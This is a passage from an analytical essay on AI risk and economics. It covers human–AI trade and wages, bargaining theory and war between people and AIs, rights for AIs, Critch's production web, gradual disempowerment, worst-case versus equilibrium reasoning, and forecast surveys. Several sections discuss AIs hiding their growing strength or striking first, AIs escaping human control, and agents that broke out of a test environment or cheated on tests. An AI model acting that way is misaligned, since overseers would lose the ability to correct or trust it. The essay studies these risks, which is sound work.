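Hanson responds to this kind of danger in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He wants people and AIs to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and he wants institutions to make as few formal distinctions between them as possible. This plan for making the fourth premise true seems sensible, but it isn't evidence that the premise will be true. Current law sharply distinguishes the two groups by treating people as legal persons and AIs as property.

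### Gains from trade and the cost of staying alive

If AIs gained enough from dealing with people, law might not be needed to restrain them. Suppose an hour of an AI's work costs $1, including the cost of its robot.

| Work done in one hour | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts checked | 1,000 | 1 |
| Crates packed | 10 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But to pack one crate it has to give up checking 100 contracts, while the person gives up only one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in packing crates. With an AI, packing a crate costs 10 cents and checking a contract costs a tenth of a cent. If the person packs crates for 8 cents each, both sides gain. The buyer saves 2 cents a crate, and an hour's pay buys the person 80 contract checks, which would have taken her 80 hours to do herself.

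Yet in a ten-hour day she earns 80 cents. If food, water and shelter cost $5 a day, she starves, even though every trade she made was worthwhile. Her wage can't rise above 10 cents an hour, because the buyer would then use an AI instead. An AI-hour would have to cost at least $5 before packing crates could support her. That could happen if computing power stayed scarce, but her wage falls as AIs become cheaper. AIs may also compete for the land and energy needed to produce her food, which would raise her living costs above $5 a day.

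Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between people and AIs will remain worthwhile for much longer than many expect, partly because people may stay better at some tasks and partly because of comparative advantage. The crate example supports their view on trade but not on wages. Hanson doesn't rely on wages either. He notes that most horses could no longer earn their keep once cars replaced them, and he accepts that a sudden transition to an AI economy could leave most people unable to earn a living. He recommends insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

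People in his scenario live on what they own. At a 5% return, someone who needs $5 a day must own about $36,500 in assets. Many people own much less, and those who own enough are safe only if the law continues to protect their property.

The gains from trade give AIs little reason to respect people's property. As Byrnes argued, taking can be more profitable than trading. In one example, buying from a person saves the buyer only 20 cents a day, while solar panels on the land under her house might earn $20 a day. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, whose author has moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, starts from the same comparison. People's safety then depends on what an AI would lose by stealing, which depends on who enforces the law.

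### Why rivals fight when both could do better

Political scientists such as James Fearon and Robert Powell have studied why wars happen even though they destroy part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two rivals want a territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect 50 from a war and the weaker side 30. Any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

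The two sides may still fight if each misjudges the other's strength, or even with perfect information if one of them cannot commit to keeping the deal. The danger is greatest when power is shifting. Suppose people and AIs are dividing resources worth 100 in this decade and another 100 in the next. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on, but each side again loses 10 by fighting. People would have an 80% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance in the next decade.

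- If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10, or 150.
- If they wait, they get at most 100 in this decade. In the next, the AIs could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 80, from a war, so they would never leave people more than 20. The total is at most 120.

People therefore attack, although peace could make both sides better off. For example, if people kept everything in this decade and 60 in the next, they would get 160 and the AIs 40, compared with 150 and 30 from a war. The AIs would promise this now. But in the next decade they could get 80 by fighting and only 40 by keeping the promise, so people have no reason to believe them. AIs that understand this have a reason to hide their growing strength or to strike first.

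### Rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to misaligned AIs of roughly human ability. The AIs' owners can legally delete or retrain them at will, and governments would help them do so. The table shows illustrative payoffs.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

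The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to destroy them. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted could work in some cases. Salib and Goldstein imagine that people still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, so that the AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obedience to war, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would be possible, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. AIs might also doubt that people would keep for long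 a promise that required them to give up so much.

They therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a small bargain like this, and both sides can repeat it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could gain by attacking.

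This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. If each trade counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. This is plausible if trades are daily, since it means discounting the future by less than about 20% a year, but hardly anyone is patient enough if trades are yearly.

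Contract rights would make peace easier to sustain but would not guarantee it. Both sides attacking would still be an equilibrium, since an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The more the trades are worth, the less trust peace requires. If the whole series is worth 6,000 to each side, a party does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If the series is worth 10,000, a one in six chance is enough.

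Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and when researchers gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, those Israelis were more likely to vote for peace. However, the people on each side had similar abilities and continued to need each other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs that could reliably overpower humanity might not need or fear people at all. Their proposal is most useful for AIs that could do great harm but might lose a war with humanity.

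### Competition as the danger

Hanson trusts competition to discipline AIs and their makers, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch fears that it will remove people from the economy. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines software that can manage a company's staff better than its managers can. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and power supply form what Critch calls a production web. They begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than people can follow, until together they can run without human help.

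For a long time the results look excellent. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered, and countries with strict rules lose business to laxer ones. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, people are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

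No AI in the story plans to kill anyone. Critch retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting one AI or one company would leave the pressure on the others unchanged. Drexler's limited services would face the same pressure, since a web of services could exclude people just as a web of agents could.

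One objection is that some of Critch's AIs must be misaligned. An AI that really served its shareholders would notice that they were running out of water and spend money on water. Keeping people alive should also cost very little in such a rich economy. Suppose one company grows by 30% a year, while another spends 1% of its wealth on people each year and grows by 29%. After 50 years, the second company is still about two thirds as large as the first.

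Critch answers that keeping people in charge puts a company at a disadvantage. In his account, a board first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to go ahead without them. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but a board that was the only one to do so would fall behind. If waiting for human approval cuts a company's growth from 30% to 15% a year, it will be less than a tenth of its rival's size after 20 years. The pressure is already visible on a small scale at Anthropic, where agents spend most of their sessions waiting for people.

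This makes the story more plausible, though the final disaster still requires governments to fail for a long time. Economists' standard remedy for companies that use up water or air without paying is to tax or ration the use. Hanson similarly wants liability law extended to failures that hurt outsiders more than the companies responsible. Such laws would work only if governments were still able and willing to enforce them against the production web.

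### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did the work and the policing and generated the tax revenue, every state could become less responsive in the same way.

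People might then lose influence without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control a shrinking part of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy. The early signs could be misleading, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI automates most tasks, then collapse shortly before it automates the last ones.

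The obvious remedies may create new problems. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A country that restricted AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that didn't. The most damaging point for Hanson's argument is that law is one of the institutions at risk. The people who write, interpret and enforce laws today have the same basic needs as everyone else, which would not be true of AIs that replaced them.

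Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out protest, political conflict and changes in how people think about AI. People may react long before they become powerless, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

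Jedlička is right that a steady decline is only one possible path. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer mainly that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others, which doesn't show that resistance would fail. People would have to resist while they still have leverage, though, and early prosperity might discourage them. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since he thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

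Hanson, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks that AIs' share of wealth might rise for a long time, partly because owners would lose some income to AI agents they couldn't supervise closely. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 5%. After 99 years, AIs would own half of all wealth, and people would be about 125 times as rich as at the start. Hanson would count this as a success, but Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss of human potential if people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends.

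Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AIs' ownership of assets to slow the shift in wealth, whereas Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own assets so that they have something to lose in a war. Restricting ownership makes more sense if AIs are too weak to win a war, and granting it if they might win but would rather trade. Neither policy removes the weakness in Hanson's retirement plan, which is that if AIs own half of everything, they will probably also have a good deal of influence over the laws that protect the other half.

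## Worst-case reasoning and equilibrium reasoning

In the dispute over whether law would protect people, Hanson asks what most AIs would do, as economists tend to. His critics ask what the most dangerous AI could do, which is how people who work in computer security tend to approach such questions.

Suppose a shop is losing stock to thieves. An economist would start with the typical thief, who steals less, or goes to another shop, when the risk of arrest rises. A guard costs $40,000 a year. If the first guard would prevent $90,000 of theft, the second another $50,000 and the third another $20,000, the shop should hire two. Some people will still steal, but stopping them would cost more than they take. This is equilibrium reasoning, which means working out how people respond to incentives and where their responses settle, then comparing the benefit of doing a little more (the marginal benefit)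 with its cost (the marginal cost).

A security engineer assessing a shop would ask whether anyone could steal the stock. This is worst-case reasoning, which judges a plan by how it does in the most damaging possible case. Cryptographers, for example, call a cipher broken if there is any practical way to read messages without the key, even if nobody has ever used that method.

### Three rules applied to one decision

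Decision theorists express these habits as rules. Let L(a, s) be the loss from policy a in state s of the world, let P(s) be the probability of that state, and let utility U be minus the loss.

- **Expected loss:** choose the policy with the lowest Σ P(s) × L(a, s).
- **Worst loss:** choose the policy whose largest L(a, s) in any state is lowest.
- **Maxmin expected utility:** start with a set C of priors, each of which assigns a probability to every state. For each policy, find the lowest value of Σ P(s) × U(a, s) under any prior in C. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

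Suppose a company can release an AI system now or test it for another year. Testing would find and fix any fault, but customers would lose a year's benefits, worth $10 billion. The table shows the losses in billions of dollars.

| | No fault | Minor fault | Severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Test for a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The company's best guess is a 10% chance of a minor fault and a 0.5% chance of a severe one. It might also admit that it doesn't know the second figure well, and consider a range of priors.

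| Rule | Release now | Test for a year | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 7 | 10 | Release |
| Worst loss | 1,000 | 10 | Test |
| Maxmin utility, severe fault 0.1% to 2% | −22 | −10 | Test |
| Maxmin utility, severe fault 0.1% to 0.7% | −9 | −10 | Release |

Maxmin expected utility gives the same answer as expected loss when C contains a single prior, and the same answer as worst loss when C contains every possible prior, because one of those priors makes the worst state certain. Much of the disagreement between cautious and relaxed people may therefore be about which probabilities are reasonable enough to include in C. In this example, the choice changes when the highest plausible chance of a severe fault passes 0.8%.

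In 1989 the decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people who satisfy certain axioms choose as if by the maxmin rule. Their axioms are weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's in one important way, which allows for a common reaction to unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. A range of probabilities for red in the second urn, from 40% to 60%, explains this preference, though no single probability can. With that range, a bet that pays $100 if a chosen colour is drawn from the second urn is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn.

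*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this rule with a stricter test: one option is objectively better only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. When the priors range from 0.1% to 2%, neither releasing nor testing is objectively better. The company still has to choose, so it falls back on the maxmin rule, which favours caution.

### The security mindset and the search for rare failures

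The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card to send to the company, which would post the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that anyone could have live ants sent to a stranger by writing the stranger's address on the card. He thought good engineers ask how to make things work, while security professionals ask how to make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody causes on purpose, such as damage from floods and lightning.

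Yudkowsky applied the same mindset to AI in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. A security expert in the dialogue imagines a program that receives a kilobyte of data at a time, so it has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If the program misbehaves on 10^100 of them, a random input has only a one in 10^2,300 chance of triggering the misbehavior. Testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find such an input before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may be able to find one.

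The expert adds that optimisation matters more than hostility. A strong search for some result can lead to the rare state in which a safeguard fails, even if the searcher means no harm. Yudkowsky's case for treating AI as a security problem depends on this premise.

Suppose an automatic grader wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million. A student who submits a faulty proof by mistake will almost never get it accepted. With the grader's accuracy unchanged, an agent that keeps submitting different faulty proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted within a million independent attempts, and it will need far fewer attempts if it learns from the rejections.

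A good safety record can therefore mislead. If a safeguard doesn't fail in a million ordinary uses, its failure rate in ordinary use is probably below three in a million, but this is weak evidence of how well it will hold against a system looking for a way around it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment did so only to find the answers to a test.

The premise doesn't apply to every AI failure, however. A rare failure becomes likely only if the system can reach it and pursuing the system's goal leads there. Much of the cheating among Vaid's agents, for example, looked more like imitation than search.

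Yudkowsky distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", blocking the attacks one can imagine, from the deeper skill of relying on fewer assumptions. An ordinary paranoid who worries about thieves reading a password file encrypts it and hides the key. Someone with the deeper skill stores the passwords only in a scrambled form that nobody can easily reverse, so stealing the file is much less useful. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because a thief who found two could probably get the rest.

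For AI, he recommends that developers design a system to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, so that a wrong guess about how fast it could improve does no harm. He also recommends letting it use only the abilities people have approved, instead of every ability nobody has forbidden.

This is good advice where developers can follow it. The Fermat project had a similar safeguard in Lean, a proof checker. But developers can't list everything a trained network can do, and most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker.

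### What worst-case reasoning leaves out

Schneier has also warned against taking the habit too far. His *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) criticises people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain, partly because they consider only half of the risks and benefits. When ash from an Icelandic volcano spread across Europe in 2010, flying risked a crash, but grounding planes could stop donated organs from reaching patients, so worst-case thinking could justify either decision.

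The worst-loss rule has this problem in the company's decision too. Suppose there is a tiny chance of an epidemic this year that would do $2 trillion of damage, and that the AI would prevent it if the company released it now. The company could lose $2 trillion by testing but only $1 trillion by releasing, so the worst-loss rule favours releasing, even if the chance of the epidemic is one in a trillion.

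Schneier also objects to making people prove that a nightmare is impossible before they may act. A related objection about AI is that Yudkowsky treats the system as an adversary before anyone has shown that it is one. Banks, by contrast, know that thieves exist. Whether an AI will look for gaps in its safeguards depends on whether it has goals and whether those goals conflict with what people want, and worst-case reasoning can't prove either point. Yudkowsky can reply that his argument requires only strong optimisation, not hostility, but he still has to show that the AI would be optimising for something the safeguards prevent. Tests in which agents cheat provide some evidence of this. Worst-case reasoning is clearly appropriate against people who try to misuse AI, since they are adversaries.

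### Cowen's marginal question

In a 2023 column carried by Advisor Perspectives, Cowen complains that people worried about AI start with the wrong question, the probability that it is an existential threat. Nobody can sensibly say zero, so they then ask whether any risk of extinction is acceptable. Cowen would rather assume that nobody is going to stop AI and ask what to do about it. His answer is to work on making it safer and more likely to reduce other risks.

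This approach requires an estimate of how much a measure would change the risk, but not of the total risk. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The calculation is the same whether the risk falls from 1% to 0.99% or from 20% to 19.99%. If a life is worth $10 million, as American agencies assume, the programme would be worth its cost even if it lowered the risk by only one in 8 million.

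Cowen's method can therefore justify a lot of safety work without agreement on the probability of doom. However, the effect of a safety programme may be as hard to estimate as that probability. If this one lowered the risk by only one in a billion, it would cost more than $1 billion per life saved.

His method is less useful for the largest decisions. No individual researcher can stop AI, so it makes sense for a researcher to take its development as given. The American and Chinese governments acting together might be able to stop it, or at least greatly slow it. They would need to know roughly how large the total risk was, because they would be deciding whether to accept it.

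Cowen also points out that in 2023 financial markets showed no sign of expecting a catastrophe, and that pessimists he asked had almost never adjusted their investments. He thinks there would probably be a period before a catastrophe when investors could profit from betting on turmoil. The calm in the markets is therefore some evidence that traders did not expect mounting alarm. It is much weaker evidence about a sudden catastrophe, because no one would survive to profit from betting on it.

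### Catastrophic tails

Economists can compare expected costs and benefits only if the expected loss is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the expected loss may not be finite. He began with 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which on average implied about a 5% chance of more than 7°C. After allowing for gases that warming would release from soils, he assumed a 5% chance of warming eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of it exceeding 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

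That uncertainty is central to Weitzman's argument. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, scientists have to estimate its width from limited data, none of it from a world that hot. Extreme outcomes are therefore much more likely than they would be if the width were known. The distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls relatively slowly as they get worse. In his model, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of a little extra future consumption has no upper limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

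To get a finite answer, he assumed a minimum level of consumption below which people die. If avoiding certain death is worth 100 times a person's annual consumption, and people have a risk aversion of 2, that minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. But the answer depends heavily on the value put on survival, and he thought civilisation's survival should be valued at much more than 100 times annual consumption.

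Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he used a simpler model to explain those conditions. With the numbers in one of his examples, a collapse in consumption that is ten times deeper is about 316 times less likely and 32 times worse. Each tenfold step therefore adds a tenth as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total approaches a finite limit. With the numbers in another, a collapse ten times deeper is 100 times less likely and 316 times worse. Each step then adds about three times as much as the step before, and the total grows without limit.

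Nordhaus illustrates the practical difference with building codes. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and require buildings to stand 100 metres from a fault. They then consider rarer earthquakes, with chances of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best distance hardly changes, they can safely stop. But if it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best policy and no natural place to stop.

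Nordhaus doubts that such cases are common. The theorem requires the loss to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with these preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^20. He also found that past collapses in consumption did not have fat enough tails to produce the dismal result. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

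Nordhaus's reply applies fairly well to AI. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, but Jones's model treats the loss as finite, so even a fairly small chance of it can be compared with other losses and gains. People who count all future generations will put the loss much higher. For AI, though, the main uncertainty is the probability of the catastrophe rather than its size, and we have no historical record for estimating that probability.

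He also noticed that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If nothing could deflect the very largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much people spend on deflection. Similarly, if no safeguard could contain the most powerful AI imaginable, the possibility of such an AI is not a reason to spend more on safeguards, though it could be a reason not to build one.

### Economists who plan for the worst and programmers who don't

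Worst-case reasoning is well established in economics. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), climate economists use maxmin rules or rules that minimise the largest regret when they cannot assign probabilities. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the state that occurs. In the company's original decision, releasing could lead to a regret of 990 and testing to at most 10, so minimising the largest regret also favours testing.

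The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (2004), borrow a method called robust control from engineering. A decision-maker starts with a model that is probably wrong in some way, and considers other models close to it. She then chooses as if "a perverse nature" would pick the model that hurts her most. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, give a version in which this imaginary opponent can change the probabilities but pays a penalty for moving far from the original ones. The policy's adjusted loss is then

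ξ × ln Σ P(s) × exp(L(a, s)/ξ)

A high ξ heavily penalizes the opponent for changing the decision-maker's model, so she mostly trusts it. With a ξ of 2,000, the company's loss from releasing rises from 7 to 8.5, still below the 10 from testing. With a ξ of 500, the opponent raises the chance of a severe fault from 0.5% to 3.6%, and the loss from releasing becomes 17.7, so the company should test.

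Robust control avoids one problem with worst-case reasoning, because the penalty keeps very unlikely states from automatically determining the choice. But the opponent can only change the probabilities of states the model already includes. If an economist's model has no state in which AI takes over, even a very cautious use of the method will not add one.

Computer scientists often care more about typical cases than the worst one. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, needs about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items. In its simplest form, an unlucky starting order can raise that to about 500 billion. Programmers use it anyway because such orders are rare. They would be much less willing to rely on the average if someone hostile could choose the order, but making some of the program's choices at random can restore most of the protection.

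Even cryptographers need average-case analysis. A code that is hard to break only for a few unusual keys is useless, because people choose their keys at random. Cryptographers therefore want typical keys to withstand the best attack anyone can carry out.

### When to use each habit

Equilibrium reasoning works best when failures are small, fairly independent and correctable. A company whose AI agents issue refunds can accept some mistakes, and stop improving its checks when preventing one more mistake would cost more than the refund. It also has to consider that customers may ask for more refunds once they learn that the agents grant them easily.

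Worst-case reasoning is more appropriate when something may be searching for a way to cause a failure and a single failure would do permanent harm. The same company shouldn't give its agents control of the account that holds all its money just because they have made few mistakes with refunds. Restricting access has little downside, so the company can do it without knowing exactly how likely a theft is.

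An existential catastrophe from AI would be permanent by definition, but people disagree about whether an AI would search for ways to cause one or to escape control. The case for a precaution therefore depends heavily on what it sacrifices. Making an AI pause for approval before it uses a new ability sacrifices fairly little, so even a modest suspicion could justify it. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would mean sacrificing far more, including any medical advances the AI would have made, so its supporters need to show that catastrophe is reasonably likely, not just possible.

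## Whether economists and AI experts forecast different economies

Many people believe economists expect much less from AI than technologists do. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, who wrote that Silicon Valley takes it for granted that AI will rapidly reshape the labour market, while economists often discuss AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". This contrast may hold for each profession as a whole, or only for its best-known members.

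### Published forecasts

The economist Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (a model by the research group Epoch AI), and twelve are below 3. Cunningham separates AI insiders from economists and institutionalists, and concludes that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, rather than about how the economy would respond.

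Some of his entries support this well, including two that Anton Korinek co-wrote. In one, AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and speeds up innovation, which adds 2.8 points to annual growth. The other is the full-automation model with growth of about 18% a year, which AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts with Acemoglu's estimate. Korinek and Acemoglu are both leading economists, so this very wide gap is within one profession.

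Many of the low estimates also assume limits on what AI can do. Goldman Sachs counted only tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and left out robots. The Penn Wharton Budget Model left out new products. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), Cunningham complains that most academic forecasts assume no further growth in AI's capabilities.

But published estimates are poor evidence of what a profession believes, because they come only from people who chose to publish, some of whom doubt their own models. Ege Erdil, lead author on Epoch's model, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

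### Asking both groups the same questions

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups the same questions: economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and the general public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Experts received $100 an hour.

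Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists, 27 industry employees and 25 policy researchers, or 2.5% of the people they had contacted. Of 54 superforecasters, 38 took part, as did 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those who didn't, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to economists from under-represented regions and levels of experience, which changed the results little. This weighting can't correct for any difference in views between economists who were willing to spend eight hours forecasting AI and those who weren't.

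Respondents forecast growth overall, and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

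AI counts as having an ability only if it does the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The table shows median forecasts of annual growth. "AI experts" combines the industry employees and policy researchers, so the term is not a synonym for computer scientists.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
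|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists' and AI experts' overall forecasts hardly differ. The economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2025–29 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, so the economists weren't especially dismissive of AI.

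Under rapid AI progress, however, the median forecast for annual growth by the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. The economy would double in 20 years at the first rate and in 13 at the second. The optimists in each group were further apart, with a quarter of AI experts expecting growth of at least 10% and a quarter of economists expecting at least 4.5%. The most cautious quarter of each group gave almost the same answers, about 3% or less.

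The AI experts were also more pessimistic about workers' prospects. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected labour's share of output to fall to 40% by 2050 and unemployment to reach 8%, while economists expected 45% and 6%. The professions differed more on policy. About 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 35% of AI experts and 57% of the public.

No group's median came anywhere near explosive growth, even under rapid AI. The economists mostly cited slow adoption and other familiar bottlenecks.

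### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's explanation by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and for growth in 2025–29 they found that

- 78.7% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
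- 16.1% came from economists disagreeing with one another about growth within a scenario
- 4.9% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen
- 0.3% came from economists disagreeing about how likely the scenarios were.

Only the 16.1% and the 0.3% measure disagreement between people. Karger and colleagues therefore conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree much more about what advanced AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. Adding the AI experts barely changes the figures, which become 15.5% and 0.4%.

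The 0.3% is so small partly because of how economists answered another question. The variance that comes from disagreement about AI's progress is

d² × Var(p)

where p is the chance an economist gives to rapid AI, and d is how much faster the economy would grow with rapid AI than without it. The published figures imply that d is about 1 percentage point and that p typically varies by about 8 percentage points between economists. That gives 1² × 0.08², or 0.0064, which is about 0.3% of the total variance of 2.23.

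An economist who raises the chance of rapid AI from 10% to 20% raises her growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. If economists thought rapid AI would add 10 points to growth, the same disagreement about its likelihood would contribute 0.64, more than the 0.36 that now comes from disagreement about growth within a scenario.

Disagreement about AI's progress therefore matters little among these economists, mainly because they think rapid progress would add little to growth. This is a good argument against Cunningham, and perhaps a better one than the percentages. Economists who assume AI surpasses people at most tasks still expect growth of only 3.5%, so they must disagree with someone who expects 30% about more than how good AI will become.

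Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario bundles many abilities together, so two economists could both assume rapid AI progress and imagine quite different machines. Some of the 16.1% may therefore be disagreement about AI. They think this effect is small, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. But that departure could matter a lot, since growth models depend heavily on whether machines can do physical work.

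The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so any disagreement about AI progress after that is counted as disagreement about economics in the 2050 forecasts. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few outliers from dominating the variance, but the outliers' forecasts are the ones that most resemble the insiders'.

### A monthly panel of experts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, which began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. Panellists answer five or six forecasting questions a month, explain their reasoning and can win prizes for accuracy. The first three rounds drew 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

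Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert on 68 forecasts about topics such as mathematics, robotaxis and drug discovery. Four groups make six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

They regard 32 as close to what chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of getting 32 or more by luck would be only about 1%. But the same people answered several versions of each question, so the comparisons are far from independent, and the extra dozen could easily be due to chance. Differences between individuals were much larger. When asked about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30%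 or less.

In February 2026, the panel also answered a shorter version of the growth survey. Karger and colleagues report the medians, this time with separate figures for computer scientists.

| | Chance of rapid AI by 2030 | Growth 2045–49, overall | Growth 2045–49, rapid AI | Middle half of answers, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% to 5.6% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.8% to 10.0% |
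| Industry and policy | 23% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% to 11.1% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.5% to 5.1% |

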